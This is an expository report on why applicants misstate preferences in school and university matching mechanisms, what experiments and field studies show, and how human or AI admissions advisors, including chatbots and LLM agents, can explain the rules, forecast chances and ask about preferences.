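Most of these misreports did not change which school a parent got. A mother who gets her second choice, for example, would have got it however she ordered her bottom five schools. Only 14 parents got a different school from the one an honest list would have got them, and all 14 did worse, by an average of 2.4 places in their own ranking.

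Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, found much the same with 1,022 participants and only three schools. When participants had no right to appeal, 29% ranked honestly under deferred acceptance. About 9% of the false lists changed the person's assignment, always for the worse. Under immediate acceptance, where a false list can help, 28% ranked honestly. Almost two thirds of the false lists there changed the assignment, and about 60% of those changes were harmful.

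### Why the honesty rates differ so much

The two 2026 results are unusually low, as earlier experiments often found far more honesty. According to Freer and colleagues, the share of participants who ranked honestly under deferred acceptance was between 55% and 72% in Chen and Sönmez's 2006 experiment, which most later ones imitate, and above 90% in some others. Guillen and Veszteg's *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (2019) found that 68% ranked honestly under the ordinary mechanism. Freer and colleagues cite a low of 16% from Guillen and Veszteg's work, but in the 2019 paper that is the share who found the best strategy in a deliberately reversed version of the mechanism.

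Part of the gap may come from how researchers count honest lists. Freer and colleagues call a list honest only if all seven schools are in their true order, so a list that swaps a parent's two least favourite schools doesn't count. But Cerrone and colleagues' experiment used only three schools. Someone who ranked three schools at random would match their true order one time in six, so 29% is low even by a strict standard.

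What participants know about each other's preferences probably matters more, because someone who can see that eleven others want the same school has something to strategise about. In Chen and Sönmez's experiment, participants knew nothing about what the others wanted. Freer and colleagues showed participants how popular each school was, and Cerrone and colleagues showed them everyone's preferences. Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice*, notes that honesty fell in several earlier experiments when applicants learned more about other people's preferences.

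Experimenters also usually avoid telling participants that honesty is the best strategy, because many would just obey. Real admissions systems do tell applicants this, and the medical students had heard it many times, which may be why 77% of them ranked honestly. Real applicants typically have both the popularity figures and the official advice, so neither 26% nor 77% is a safe forecast for a particular city. No single experiment has varied all these features, so the size of each effect is unknown.

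### Why people misreport when it cannot help them

Misunderstanding is still the obvious explanation, although the quiz results seem to count against it. Guillen and Veszteg argue that such quizzes test whether people can follow the instructions, which is much easier than seeing why a false list can't help. A parent can work through three rounds of applications and rejections without seeing what they imply for her own list. Hermstrüwer found that telling participants the best strategy strongly increased honesty under deferred acceptance, which suggests that they hadn't already worked it out.

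Intelligence doesn't reliably prevent misreporting. Medical students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were slightly more likely to rank honestly, but among Freer and colleagues' participants, higher scorers were less likely to do so. One possible reason is that the medical students already knew that ranking honestly was best. A clever person who hasn't been told this may think of more ways to outsmart the system.

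The evidence that distrust leads people to misreport is mixed. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that 97.3% of the medical students trusted the match to run its algorithm honestly. Fewer than 50 did not, too few for the experiment to have had much chance of detecting an effect of distrust. Parents may be warier. Shorrer and Sóvágó quote a report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had vigorously promoted honest ranking. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it, and they commonly followed their own inaccurate theories of how the match worked.

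The best evidence is for low expected chances. In late 2011 the Hungarian government unexpectedly cut funded places in some subjects. In business and economics they fell from 4,900 to 250, while most other subjects lost few or none. Comparing the two groups of subjects, Shorrer and Sóvágó estimate that the cut raised the rate of mistakes among school-leavers by 19 percentage points, from a baseline of 6%. An obligation to work in Hungary began at the same time, but it applied in every subject, so it doesn't easily explain the much larger rise in subjects with deep cuts. Their later article, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), confirms the effect of selectivity with two methods.

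In the medical experiment, people with low test scores also misreported more often: 28.6% of those in the second-lowest tenth did so, against 14.0% in the second-highest. The scores were random, so weaker students could not have caused the difference. Chilean university applicants also tend to omit programmes that are unlikely to admit them, even when they have room left on their lists, according to *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025).

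People tend to misreport what they want when their chances of getting it are low, but this pattern doesn't explain why. Some may believe that an unlikely option uses up a valuable place on the list, as it can under immediate acceptance. Others may see that honesty would gain them little and not bother. Still others may be protecting themselves from disappointment.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin proposed this last explanation and looked for signs of it in existing experimental data. In *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022) independently developed a fuller theory. In their model, a student compares the school she gets with the schools she had hoped for, and getting a worse school hurts her more than getting a better one pleases her.

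Take Ana again, under deferred acceptance. She is certain of East, which is worth 70 to her, and has a 10% chance of North, which is worth 100. An honest list is worth 73 on average, so she should include North. But the model subtracts a cost for the risk of disappointment:

Λ × *p* × (1 − *p*) × the difference in value between the two schools

Here *p* is her chance of North, and Λ measures how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. If Λ is 2, the reduction is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 30, or 5.4. The honest list is then worth 67.6, so she is better off leaving North out and taking East without feeling a loss. If her chance of North were 60%, the honest list would be worth 73.6 even after the reduction, and she would include North. With Λ at 2, she is better off including North only when her chance is above 50%.

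The model also predicts that if a student puts her third-favourite school first, she will list her second-favourite above her favourite and keep the other schools in their true order. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that the most common misreports in Li's laboratory data fit this pattern. However, someone who simply moves the most competitive schools furthest down would often produce the same list.

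Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested this more directly. They asked a random half of the medical students in their study where they expected to end up, and reminded them of their answer just before they submitted their lists. If students were managing their disappointment, the reminder might have changed what they did, but it had no detectable effect. This isn't a strong test, since students presumably had expectations without a reminder.

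If the theory is right for some people, their lists are not mistakes. Ana would know she was giving up a chance of North and think the peace of mind worth it. An advisor that "corrected" her list would make her worse off by her own standards, so it needs to find out whether she has misunderstood the rules or would rather not get her hopes up.

A last explanation is that people follow a default, though this accounts for honest lists better than for false ones. In most experiments participants see the schools in order of payment, and a confused participant may copy that order. Guillen and Veszteg tested this with 209 students in Tokyo. In their reversed version of deferred acceptance, applications start from the bottom of the list, so the best strategy is to submit the true order upside down. Only 16% did so, while 31% submitted their true order even though it now worked against them. Since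 68% had been honest under the ordinary version, perhaps half of that honesty came from people copying the order they saw. Half may be too high, because the reversed rule is strange enough to confuse people who would have understood a normal one. Still, an honest list is weak evidence that a user understands why she should submit it.

### Who pays, and how much

Most false lists cost the person nothing, partly because people misreport most when they have little chance anyway.

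| Setting | Share who misreported | Share of misreports that changed the person's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli psychology programmes (Hassidim and colleagues) | 19.5% of lists that could show it | 2–8% |
| Hungarian admissions (Shorrer and Sóvágó) | 11% | 12.3–18.7% |
| Experiment with parents (Freer and colleagues) | 74% | about 18% |
| Experiment with three schools (Cerrone and colleagues) | 71% | about 9% |

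The Israeli range in the last column comes from Meisner and von Wangenheim, who give 1–20% for the Australian misreports. The shares who misreported can't be compared between field studies and experiments, because the field studies detect only the most blatant cases, while the experiments count every departure from a person's true order of preference.

The exceptions can be expensive. In Hungary, they cost an average of $6,600, while income per person was about $10,300 in 2013. Multiplying the two Hungarian percentages suggests that between 1 in 75 and 1 in 50 applicants lost a waiver they could have had.

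Weaker applicants misreport more often, but stronger applicants can lose more by doing so. In the medical experiment, students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, while the others earned $22.80. Part of this gap exists because students with low scores both misreported more and earned less. But the gap persisted among students with similar scores, and it was widest among high scorers, who could have had the $50 programme just by asking for it. Women were also eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport, so men gained on average from other people's mistakes.

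These mistakes can reduce inequality. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that Hungarian applicants from better-off families were more likely to make them, other things being equal. When one of these applicants failed to claim a waiver, it often went to someone poorer. Many poorer applicants list only funded places, so the mistake could also let someone attend university who otherwise would not have gone. An advisor that fixed every such list would help its own users but take waivers away from some of these students. Advisors should still correct a user's mistake, but this effect is a reason to make the same help available to everyone.

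Some mistakes turn out to be worse than they looked because applicants learn their exam results too late to correct them. Hungarian applicants submit their lists in February and take their final exams in May and June. In July they may reorder the list or drop places, but they can't add any. An applicant who left out the funded place because she expected poor marks can't add it if her marks are good.

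### What an advisor can tell from a draft list

The clearest warning sign is when two options differ in only one respect and the person ranks the worse one higher or leaves the better one out. An advisor that sees an unfunded biology degree listed without the funded version should ask about it straight away. It is better to open with "If they offered you this place with the fees paid, is there any reason you'd say no?" than with a correction, because the person may have a reason, such as a plan to move abroad.

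An advisor should also check whether the user's favourite school is certain to admit her but isn't at the top of her list. If the school has four seats and only three people have priority over her, she is certain to get a place by ranking it first. Freer and colleagues found that under deferred acceptance, only 1 of 24 parents in this position failed to rank the school first, compared with 16 of 48 students. An advisor for teenagers will probably see this mistake more often than one for their parents.

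Other patterns are more ambiguous. Freer and colleagues describe "skipping down", in which a participant moves one or both of the most popular schools down the list and leaves the rest in their true order. An advisor can notice this only if it already knows the user's true ranking. A list with unfilled places is also hard to interpret. The advisor can ask the user what she thinks her chances are at the schools she left out, and whether she would include them if her chances were better.

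If an AI advisor has time for only one question, it should ask about the person's first choice. Among parents who misreported under deferred acceptance, 58% had put something other than their favourite first. Asking "Is this the school you'd most like to go to, or the best one you think you can get?" would often reveal which of the two the person had listed.

None of these signs justifies changing a user's list without asking them. Most misreports are harmless, and many unusual lists are honest. A user who has to defend every choice may also start giving whatever answers will end the questioning soonest.

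### Why past lists are unsafe data

A company building an advisor might skip some of the questions and learn from past applications instead. With 100,000 old lists, it could predict what a student with given marks, interests and postcode would want. Economists have done something similar for years. Che and colleagues cite many studies that estimate what students want by assuming that the lists they submit under deferred acceptance are truthful.

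Suppose students with middling marks leave a competitive university off their lists because they expect a rejection. A model that treats the lists as true preferences will wrongly predict that similar students don't want to go there. The advisor will then not suggest it to the next such student, who will leave it off too, and her list will seem to confirm the model. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out a related error in school choice. Children often have priority at their neighbourhood school, so families who play safe rank it higher than they really would, which makes a short journey look more important to them than it is.

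An experiment in Mexico City shows how much an applicant's list of schools can depend on confidence. Bobba and Frisancho told students how well they could expect to do in the entrance exam, and under-confident students tended to add more academic schools to their lists. Bobba and Frisancho thought the students had learned something about their own ability. Hassidim and colleagues find it more plausible that pessimistic students had wanted those schools all along and had been hiding it. The lists alone can't show which explanation is right, but either way, a model trained on the earlier lists would have underestimated the demand for academic schools.

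Economists have therefore developed weaker assumptions. One is that applicants list schools in their true order of preference, but that leaving a school off reveals nothing about what they think of it. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) defends this assumption on the ground that a cap on the length of the list never gives applicants a reason to misorder the schools they keep. Even this assumption sometimes fails, since 73 of the Israeli lists ranked an unfunded place above the same place with funding.

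Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, infer preferences from where students are admitted instead of from the lists they submit. When a known score determines who gets in, they assume that each student ends up at her favourite among the schools that would have taken her. Suppose a girl scores 620 and goes to a school with a cutoff of 600, and two other schools had cutoffs of 560 and 650. On this assumption, she prefers her school to the one with the 560 cutoff. We can't tell whether she prefers it to the one with the 650 cutoff, because she couldn't have got in there.

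This assumption still holds when a misreport is harmless, as most are, and Fack and colleagues have applied it to school choice in Paris. It fails when people lose a place because of their mistakes, as did the Hungarian students who paid for a degree they could have had for free. It also requires students to know their scores in advance, so it suits exam-based admissions better than lotteries.

For an advisor, the main drawback of inferring preferences from where students ended up is that it reveals little about any one person. A student with 620 points might most want a school that required 650, but the record of her placement won't show that.

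## Explaining the rules and the user's chances

Many people who submit a list that misstates their preferences have misunderstood the rules or misjudged their chances. An AI advisor can explain how the assignment mechanism works and estimate how likely the user is to get each place. Economists have tested both kinds of help without AI, with mixed results. Some correct explanations had almost no effect, while a short warning about the risk of ending up with no school led about one in five applicants to add schools to their lists.

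### Why correct advice can fail

Guillen and Hing (2013), in *Lying through Their Teeth*, tested how easily a stranger's tip changes the list of schools a person submits. At the University of Sydney, 109 people each competed with three computer players for seats at four schools, worth $20, $15, $10 and $5. The mechanism was top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, like deferred acceptance. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. When a loop forms, the students in it get the schools they point to and leave, and the remaining students repeat the process.

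One group read a correct tip to rank the schools in order of their true value. Another read a wrong tip to be realistic and put their local school first if it was quite good. A third group read both and a fourth read neither. Guillen and Hing described the tips as the sort of thing people find in a newspaper or hear by word of mouth, and added that they were not instructions.

Without a tip, 73% of participants ranked honestly. Only 28% did so after the wrong tip and 42% after both. Even the correct tip lowered honesty, to 50%. With fewer than 30 people in each group, that drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the correct tip helped. Guillen and Hing conclude that most of the honest participants had not understood the mechanism and were just restating the values on the screen. Either tip may have made people think they could outsmart the mechanism. All nine participants who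 put their true favourite first and ended up with the $5 school said they would reconsider their ranking if they could play again.

The wrong tip is also easier to believe, as Guillen and Hing admit. Anyone can see why it might be wise to avoid a crowded school, but it is hard to explain in two sentences why it isn't. They quote a Boston mother who blogged in 2010, after the city had adopted deferred acceptance, that she loved one school but would probably rank it fourth. They present this as a misunderstanding and found no reply that corrected her, but she may have had a good reason. She believed that Boston put children on the waiting lists of their top three schools, and she didn't want to waste one of those places on a school that was very unlikely to admit her child. If she was right, she had a reason to reorder her list that the theorem doesn't cover, and an advisor that simply repeated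 "rank honestly" would have missed it.

Correct advice seems to work better when it comes from the people in charge. In *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, Guillen and Hakimov (2018) asked first-year economics students which of three essay topics they wanted. Most had the same favourite, so the top trading cycles mechanism divided the students equally between the topics. Some students received a description of the mechanism, some a statement that it was strategy-proof, and some both. The statement made students more likely to rank the topics honestly, while the description made them less likely to.

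Official advice has to compete with what other applicants say. In Ding and Schotter's *Learning and Mechanism Design* (2019), participants went through a school match and then advised their successors, as parents do. Behaviour drifted from what the designers intended, even under mechanisms where honesty is the best strategy. According to a project report for the US National Science Foundation, some of the resulting behaviour benefited parents and some harmed them. An LLM may have learned from the same kind of advice, because its training text can include parents' blogs and forums.

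Users should understand good advice even if they would get the same school by just following it. Someone who only obeys may obey the next tip too, and won't notice if the city changes its rules. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) found that advice raised truthful bidding from 20% to 47% in a strategy-proof auction. They ran similar sessions with an auction in which winners pay their own bids, so bidding one's full value earns nothing. Such comparisons help distinguish people who understand the advice from people who do whatever the experimenter seems to want.

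### A description that shows why honesty is safe

Most explanations of deferred acceptance go through the rounds of applications and rejections. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, compared this with a *menu description*, which has two steps:

1. The other applicants' lists and the priorities determine which schools are open to you. This is your menu.
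2. You get whichever school on the menu is highest on your list.

Suppose Ana's city uses deferred acceptance, and she prefers North to East and East to West. If Ben lists North first, her menu is East and West, because he has priority over her at North. Her own list can't change that menu. It only determines which of the two schools she gets, so she may as well tell the truth. Explaining this to her takes one sentence rather than a long proof.

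The experiment had 542 participants, some recruited online and some at Cornell University. Each learned about the mechanism in one of five ways, none of which included a recommendation. They then played ten rounds against three computer players, ranking four prizes in each, and answered 18 questions about whether a different list could have got them something better.

| What participants learned | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
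|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The rounds of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| The menu description, with full details of how to work out the menu | 58% | 50% |
| A plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| The menu description, without those details | 71% | 59% |

Of the people who learned the rounds, 76% could work out an entire assignment correctly on the first attempt, but the group scored about the same on the questions as people who had learned almost nothing. This fits the earlier finding that parents can pass a quiz on the mechanism and still misreport their preferences. Adding the full calculation to the menu description removed most of the description's benefit, probably because it made the one important sentence harder to notice.

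The differences in honest ranking are smaller than the differences in understanding. Gonczarowski and colleagues found that participants who scored below about 75% on understanding ranked honestly around half the time, and that a few more correct answers made little difference within this group. Above that level, most ranked honestly in 80% to 100% of rounds. Some of this may reflect how attentive people were, but it suggests that explanations do little to encourage honest ranking when people only half understand them.

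An advisor should therefore explain the menu first, and the rounds only if the user asks. It could tell Ana: "The other families' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools are open to you. Your own list doesn't affect that. You'll get whichever open school you rank highest." It could then check her understanding with a question like those in the experiment: "If you list East, North and West, in that order, and get West, could you have got North by putting it first?" The answer is no, because if North had been open to her, she would have got it instead of West. If Ana says yes, she hasn't understood the rules yet, even if her list happens to be honest.

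This explanation would be false under immediate acceptance, where Ana can lose East by listing it second, so the advisor has to check the rules first.

### Applicants who expect too much

Ana can use the menu argument to decide how to order the schools on her list, but not how many to include. If none of the schools she lists is on her menu, she gets nothing. She therefore needs some idea of her chances, even when the mechanism is strategy-proof.

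Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, studied this in Chile, where a national system assigns children to schools by deferred acceptance. In 2020, 48,929 applicants completed a survey after submitting their lists. Only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well. The most common reason for not adding more schools, which 35% gave, was that they expected to get into one already on the list. But applicants who faced some risk of getting no place overestimated their chances of getting one by an average of 32 percentage points. Those with almost no chance of a place thought they had nearly a 70% chance.

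The Chilean system warns people while they can still change their lists. It uses past data and the applications already submitted that year to predict each applicant's risk of getting no place. If the risk is at least 30%, a message pops up on the application site and a text message follows. Applicants just above and just below the 30% line are almost identical except for the warning, so the difference in what they do next shows the warning's effect.

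The warning led 21.6% of applicants to add schools, and almost nobody changed their list in any other way. Those who responded cut their risk of getting no place by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Because most people did nothing, the average reduction among everyone warned near the line was only about 3 points. Even so, only three of 241 similar light-touch policies in an earlier review got a larger share of people to act. Those who responded to the warning also enrolled in schools that raise test scores more.

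New Haven, Connecticut, tried a similar policy in 2020. It emailed applicants with risky lists and sent them to a simulator where they could test other lists. Near the cutoff, 13.8% added schools, and these applicants reduced their risk by 42%.

In both places, messages that encouraged people to add schools but didn't mention their risk had no effect. Chile also required some applicants to list more schools without explaining why. Students who got places this way often didn't take them, probably because their parents had added schools they didn't want. An advisor that suggests a safe school should therefore show the user her risk and ask whether she would go there.

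One of the researchers, Christopher Neilson, founded ConsiliumBots, a company that helped implement the warnings and has contracts with Chile's education ministry. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the comparison around the cutoff uses official records, which leaves the researchers little room to interpret the results in their favor.

### Add schools, but keep the order

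Under deferred acceptance, a user doesn't reduce her risk of getting no place by moving a safer school to the top of her list, though she may want to when she learns that the list is risky. She gets no place only if none of the schools she listed is on her menu, and reordering them doesn't change which schools she listed.

Suppose a girl lists three schools, and the chances that each is open to her are 30%, 40% and 50%, independently of one another. Her risk of getting no place is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. The table shows what happens if she moves her third choice to the top, or if she instead adds a fourth school with a 90% chance of being open to her.

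| Result | Honest list | Third choice moved to the top | Honest list plus a fourth school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite school | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Second favourite | 28% | 14% | 28% |
| Third favourite | 21% | 50% | 21% |
| Fourth favourite | – | – | 18.9% |
| No place | 21% | 21% | 2.1% |

Moving the third school up her list halves her chance of getting into each of the two schools she prefers to it, and her risk of getting no place stays the same. Adding a school at the bottom cuts that risk by nine tenths without reducing her chances at the schools above it.

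Real admission chances are rarely independent. If all three schools admit students by the same exam, a bad result can get her rejected by all of them, so the risk is higher than 21%. The fourth school therefore needs to be safe even after a bad result. If her city caps the list and she has filled it, she has to drop a school to add one, but the rest stay in her true order.

### Forecasts that talk people out of a school

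Warnings help people who are too optimistic. The same information can hurt someone who reads a low chance as a reason not to apply.

In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) report that Chilean university applicants make both mistakes. Among 10,390 applicants with room left on their lists, 31% left out the programme they most wanted, and another 9% ranked it below something else. Most had no real chance of getting in, so this did them no harm. But about 7% of those who left out their favourite would have got in.

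Pessimism was the main reason students mistakenly left out their favourite programme. In the study's statistical model, each additional 10 percentage points by which students underestimated their chance of getting in was associated with a 2.3-point rise in the share making this mistake, which averaged only 3%. Students who were too optimistic about their list as a whole were more likely to leave out a safe programme. An advisor that gives everyone the same encouragement, or the same caution, will make one group's mistakes worse.

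Larroucau and colleagues tested more precise help in the 2022 admissions round. The ministry emailed early applicants a link to a personal web page, and about 30,000 of them opened it. Everyone saw basic facts about the programmes on their list. Some students also saw their own score next to the scores of the first and last students admitted in the previous two years. Others saw those scores and a set of alerts:

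- If the chance at a programme was below 1%, a red alert said so and encouraged the student to add more programmes.
- If the chance of getting any place was below 99%, the page recommended adding safer programmes.
- If the student was almost certain to get her first choice, it suggested considering more ambitious ones.

Students who saw only the past scores changed their lists more often than students who saw only the basic facts, but their results did not measurably improve. The alerts had more effect. Among students whose original lists would not have got them a place, 4.0% of those who saw the alerts got one, compared with 2.8% of those who received no information about their chances. This 44% increase is only weakly significant once the analysis allows for the number of outcomes tested. The evidence for a lasting benefit is stronger. Two years later, 2.8% of the students with alerts had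 gained a place or a better one and were still in that programme, compared with 2.1% of those without. The alerts did not lead students to shorten their lists.

A nationwide version followed in 2023, showing students past cutoffs for every programme and live estimates of their own chances. Larroucau and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubled initially unmatched students' chance of getting a place.

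The alert for a chance below 1% would be the easiest to get wrong. If an advisor tells a boy only that he has a 3% chance at North, he may take this as advice to drop North, as many Hungarian applicants seem to have done with funded places once these became scarce. But if the list is free and has no cap, keeping North does him no harm, and dropping it reduces his chance there to zero. The loss is greater if the forecast was wrong and his real chance was 20%.

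The advisor could tell him instead: "You'll probably miss North, but keeping it first doesn't hurt your chances anywhere else. There's about a one in five chance that you won't get a place at any school on your list. Is there another school you'd be willing to go to?" He may still drop North to avoid disappointment, which is his choice.

### Chatbots that explain without recommending

Unlike a leaflet or video, a chatbot can answer the particular question a parent is stuck on. It can also reach people who would never look for the official explanation. Guillen and Hing report that when New Orleans introduced a central match, an official video about it had only 100 views by the end of the first application round.

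In *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) registered a trial of such a chatbot at the University of Tokyo. They planned to run it between January and March 2026 with 200 people, each competing against three computer players for places at four schools. Half would use ordinary deferred acceptance, where the honest list is best. The other half would use the reversed version that Guillen and Veszteg tested, where the best list is the true order in reverse. In each group of 100, 50 people would have a chatbot. The chatbot is allowed to help people understand the instructions, but not to recommend a list or reveal that a mechanism is strategy-proof.

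The reversed version makes it possible to tell whether a chatbot helps people understand the rules or merely nudges them towards honesty. Nudging would improve their lists under ordinary deferred acceptance but worsen them under the reversed version, while better understanding should improve their lists under both.

The registry entry contains no results. Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect a small effect, since learning the rounds did little to improve people's understanding of strategy-proofness, and this chatbot may not point out the property that matters. With only 50 people in each group, the trial could also easily miss an improvement of less than about 25 percentage points. A disappointing result would therefore not show that chatbots can't explain a matching mechanism. A more informative trial would test a chatbot that gives the menu description and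 checks whether the user has followed it.

### Models that fill in the list themselves

An advisor could skip the explanation and submit the list on the user's behalf. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested this in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each simulated market, the model acted separately for five applicants competing for five places. For each applicant, it received that applicant's true preferences, everyone else's preferences and a description of the rules, then chose what to submit.

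In the two markets that allow a comparison with people, the models submitted the true order under deferred acceptance 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% of people in an earlier experiment. Under immediate acceptance, the models often departed from the true order. The applicants they misreported for generally got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got if everyone's preferences had been reported truthfully, though some of these gains left other applicants worse off. The difference in the models' behavior under the two mechanisms suggests that they were responding to the incentives and not simply copying the preferences they received.

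Under top trading cycles, where honesty is also the best strategy, Gemini was honest in only about 70% to 90% of cases. The models also misreported more often when the description involved job seekers and companies rather than students or nurseries, although the rules were the same. An advisor that is honest in school admissions may therefore misreport in a job match.

Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning sometimes included the mechanism's name and best strategy, even though the instructions mentioned neither. The models had apparently recognised deferred acceptance from their training. This recognition helps if the city uses the textbook rule but could mislead a model if the rule is a local variant. Reversed deferred acceptance would be a good test of whether a model uses the stated rules or only relies on recognising a familiar mechanism.

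The experiment also gave the models the right preferences. An advisor that had misunderstood its user would submit the wrong list just as faithfully.

An advisor might need to work out an assignment from everyone's lists to illustrate the rules or estimate a user's chances. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested seven models on this task in markets with 10, 20 or 50 participants on each side. Models trained to reason step by step did well with 10. With 50 on each side and random preferences, only Gemini 2.5 Pro found any stable assignments, in 8% of cases. Giving the models exact instructions for deferred acceptance made no real difference. The models had learned the procedure but made small errors in carrying it out, and an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

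In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of six open models on college admissions problems with 5 to 20 students. In one comparison with 5 or 10 students, the reasoning model QwQ found the correct assignment 83% of the time, while Llama 70B, a larger model without special reasoning training, found it 2% of the time.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, so these scores don't show the limits of current models. An advisor also doesn't need to work through deferred acceptance itself, because a few lines of code can run it without errors on a market of any realistic size. The harder problem for an advisor outside the official system is that it doesn't have the other applicants' lists.

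### When thousands of users get the same tip

Without those lists, an advisor has to forecast from past years, and if many people follow its forecast, they can make it wrong. In June 2026, Chinese education experts warned of a surge in similar applications, according to CNA. This was a prediction, not a measurement, but it is plausible when millions of families consult a handful of tools that draw on the same published cutoffs.

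Suppose a programme has 40 places. Without the tool, 25 would go to applicants who score above 640 and the other 15 to applicants who score between 600 and 610. An applicant with 620 would be sure of a place, so the tool labels the programme safe. It gives the same advice to 200 users who score between 610 and 640, and they all add the programme to the bottom of their lists. If 30% of them don't get into any programme they ranked higher, 60 users will compete for 15 places. Their chance of getting in is then 25%, although the tool labelled the programme safe. The 15 applicants with lower scores also lose the places they would have had, even if they never used the tool.

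The damage can carry over into the next year. If the 60 users' scores are evenly spread, the new cutoff will be a little above 630. The tool will then label the programme ambitious for people who score 620. They won't apply, and the cutoff will fall again.

The tool could keep its forecast accurate by recommending the programme to fewer people. If it recommended the programme to 50 users, an average of 15 would need a place, which is the number available. But the actual number varies by chance, so to be 95% sure of having enough places, the tool would have to stop at about 35 users. Even that limit assumes users miss their higher choices independently. If one popular university raises its cutoff, many of them will miss it at the same time.

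The Chilean evidence is more reassuring. Most of the extra placements from the school warnings were at schools with spare seats. Larroucau and colleagues simulated their university trial nationwide and found that crowding would not cancel out the benefits, because many programmes had room and students' preferences varied. The information was also personal, so it didn't push everyone towards the same few programmes. They contrast this with policies that tell everyone which schools are best, which earlier studies predicted would cause much more crowding. A Chinese tool that recommends the same underrated programme to everyone with a similar score is closer to those policies than to the Chilean warnings.

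Unlike a private chatbot, Chile's ministry also sees applications as they arrive and can update its forecasts. Bó and Hakimov (2016), in *Iterative versus standard deferred acceptance*, studied a mechanism in which students apply in steps, and found that students' choices were closer to the theoretical prediction when they saw updated cutoffs between steps. A central system can also recommend only places that will still be free. Lepe (2025), in *Designing Smart School Choice Recommendations*, simulated this for all Chilean school applicants, allowing for the crowding that the recommendations would cause. In the simulation, the recommendations reduced the share of applicants without a place by up to half. Lepe works for ConsiliumBots. Nobody has yet tried the scheme with real families.

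A private advisor could try to coordinate its users by recommending one programme to some and another to others. That works only if they follow the advice. In an online matching experiment with 2,600 people, Fiala found that coordinated recommendations did no better than giving everyone full information, because too few people followed them. This was true even when following the recommendation was in everyone's interest.

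An advisor that can't see this year's applications should at least tell users which year its forecast comes from and how many other people have received the same suggestion. If a girl who scored 620 learns that 200 similar applicants are adding the same safe programme to their lists, she can add a second safe programme to hers.

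## Choosing questions that reveal what the user wants

Even a perfect forecast of a user's chances is little help if the advisor doesn't know what she wants. How much the advisor needs to know depends on the decision. A user's true ranking of schools is sometimes enough, but a patient choosing between two treatments has to weigh pain, risk and recovery time against each other. Economists and medical researchers have developed several ways to ask about preferences, and each requires a different skill from the user.

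### What each method asks and assumes

| Method | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | "What would you miss most about your current job?" | She can think of what matters and put it into words |
| Attribute weights | "Divide 100 points between pay, commute and training." | She can judge an attribute without seeing a particular job |
| Pairwise choice | "Would you rather have this job or that one?" | She can picture both well enough to compare them |
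| Discrete-choice task | A series of choices between invented jobs with different pay, commutes and training | The listed attributes explain her choices |
| Standard gamble | "Would you take East for certain, or a 70% chance of North and a 30% chance of West?" | She can think clearly about probabilities |
| Time trade-off | "How many years of life would you give up to spend the rest in full health?" | She can imagine both states of health and trade years for them |

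Open conversation is the best way to learn things the advisor didn't know to ask about. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 people who do paid online tasks to describe the tasks they liked, as if a friend would be choosing for them. One wanted to avoid anything about animals, because an earlier task had included upsetting material without a warning. Another had no microphone set up. A ranking would have missed both unless the list happened to include tasks that involved animals or needed a microphone. But people also leave out whatever doesn't occur to them. The student who wanted to live by the coast, for example, asked only for marine biology courses.

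Attribute weights look precise but are easy to misread. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) note that patients can rate every attribute as equally important, which doesn't show what they would give up. Asking users to divide 100 points among the attributes forces a trade-off, but 60 points for pay and 40 for the commute mean little until the user knows how much the jobs differ on each. If two offers differ by £500 a year and 50 minutes a day, the commute may well decide the choice despite its lower weight.

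Long lists are hard to rank. Rusak and colleagues also asked their participants to rank 50 tasks that started in random order. Most people moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest where it was. Fully sorting such a list takes about 39 moves on average, but the final rankings were only about 19 moves away from the starting order. Teams of MBA students did the same, to a lesser extent, when they ranked 31 company projects, one of which they would spend a semester on. An advisor should therefore trust the top of a long ranking more than the middle.

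Choices between two options are easier to answer, and an advisor can work out the weights from them. Suppose a woman prefers a job that pays £30,000 with a 20-minute commute to one that pays £33,000 with a 60-minute commute. Saving 40 minutes each way is then worth more than £3,000 a year to her. If she switches when the second job pays £38,000, the time saved is worth less than £8,000. The next question could set the gap at £5,500, halfway between the two. A discrete-choice task varies several attributes at once, so the advisor can estimate all the weights together. These methods usually value each attribute separately and add up the results, so they would misjudge someone who minds a long commute only when she has to drive.

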